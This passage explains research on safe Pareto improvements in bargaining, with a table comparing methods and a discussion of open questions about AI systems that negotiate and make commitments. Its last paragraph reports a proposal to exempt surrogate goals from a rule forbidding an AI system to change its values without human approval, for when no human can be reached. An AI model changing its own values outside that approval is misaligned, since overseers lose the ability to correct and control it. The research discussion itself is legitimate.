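For these games, they also calculated what share of their maximum possible gain players get on average when the other player gets their favourite SPI, and when the players adopt John Nash's 1950 compromise, which maximises the product of their gains.

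| Method | Games with a bargaining problem | Share of maximum gain, other's favourite | Share of maximum gain, Nash's compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agreed profile** | 2.66% | 13.9% | 66.6% |
| **One agreed profile, with payments** | 5.37% | 9.9% | 55.2% |
| **New objectives for representatives** | 0.22% | 46.2% | 81.8% |
| **New objectives, with copies of actions** | 0.68% | 75.4% | 92.2% |
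| **New objectives, with payments** | 7.43% | 6.7% | 53.9% |
| **Token game** | 3.17% | 14.9% | 68.3% |
| **Token game, with burning** | 3.17% | 14.1% | 68.0% |
| **Token game, with payments** | 8.35% | 8.6% | 61.7% |

Payments make agreement harder with every method, because the players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. Payments also make more SPIs possible, but that is only part of the reason. With new objectives alone, the players prefer different SPIs in only about 3% of the games in which both can gain, compared with about 61% when payments are added.

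The third column shows that a player who lets the other side choose keeps nearly half of their possible gain with new objectives, but less than a tenth in a token game with payments. The averages in the columns on gains cover different sets of games, however. Only 759 games had a bargaining problem with new objectives, compared with 29,209 for token games with payments.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not count the many games in which a token game with payments can help only one player. In those games, the player who gains nothing has no strong reason to agree, and paying for that player's consent may not be safe. In Asymmetric Chicken, for example, only player 1 can gain, and when the default would give player 1 a payoff of 6, the SPI does too. If player 1 had paid a fixed price for player 2's consent, player 1 would then be worse off by that amount.

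Sauerberg and Oesterheld intend these figures only as a rough guide. They assume that everyone knows what each SPI is worth to each player, whereas real players would have private beliefs about the default and reasons to misreport them.

### Questions that remain open

The Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly interested in negotiations between powerful AI systems that can make credible commitments. One of its concerns is timing. Suppose two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Either could promise to back down in that case, but the other could then exploit the promise by demanding more. DiGiovanni and colleagues' results assume that players commit independently of each other. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main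 argument does not need this assumption, but it has not finished checking that work.

It also questions whether players can always rule out punishment. An opponent who cannot examine a program in detail, or prefers not to, might bargain harder against any program that uses SPIs. Players also need to verify what the other side would have done if they had refused the SPI. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the other side has raised its demands because it expects a milder outcome if bargaining fails.

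The Center distinguishes two versions of the requirement that an SPI should not raise anyone's demands. Under participation independence, a player demands the same whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence also requires the player to demand what they would have demanded if they had known in advance that the other side would refuse. A player who demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI, satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence is enough, together with their assumptions about beliefs. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence matters too, but the Center says the precise argument for it is less clear.

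The answer affects when a player should adopt a surrogate goal. If an AI system adopts the goal before it decides what to demand, it will care about the threats its demands might provoke, which gives it a reason to keep those demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, it may make them too high because it expects any threats to be harmless. Developers could also accidentally prevent a system from adopting a surrogate goal, for instance by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any human.
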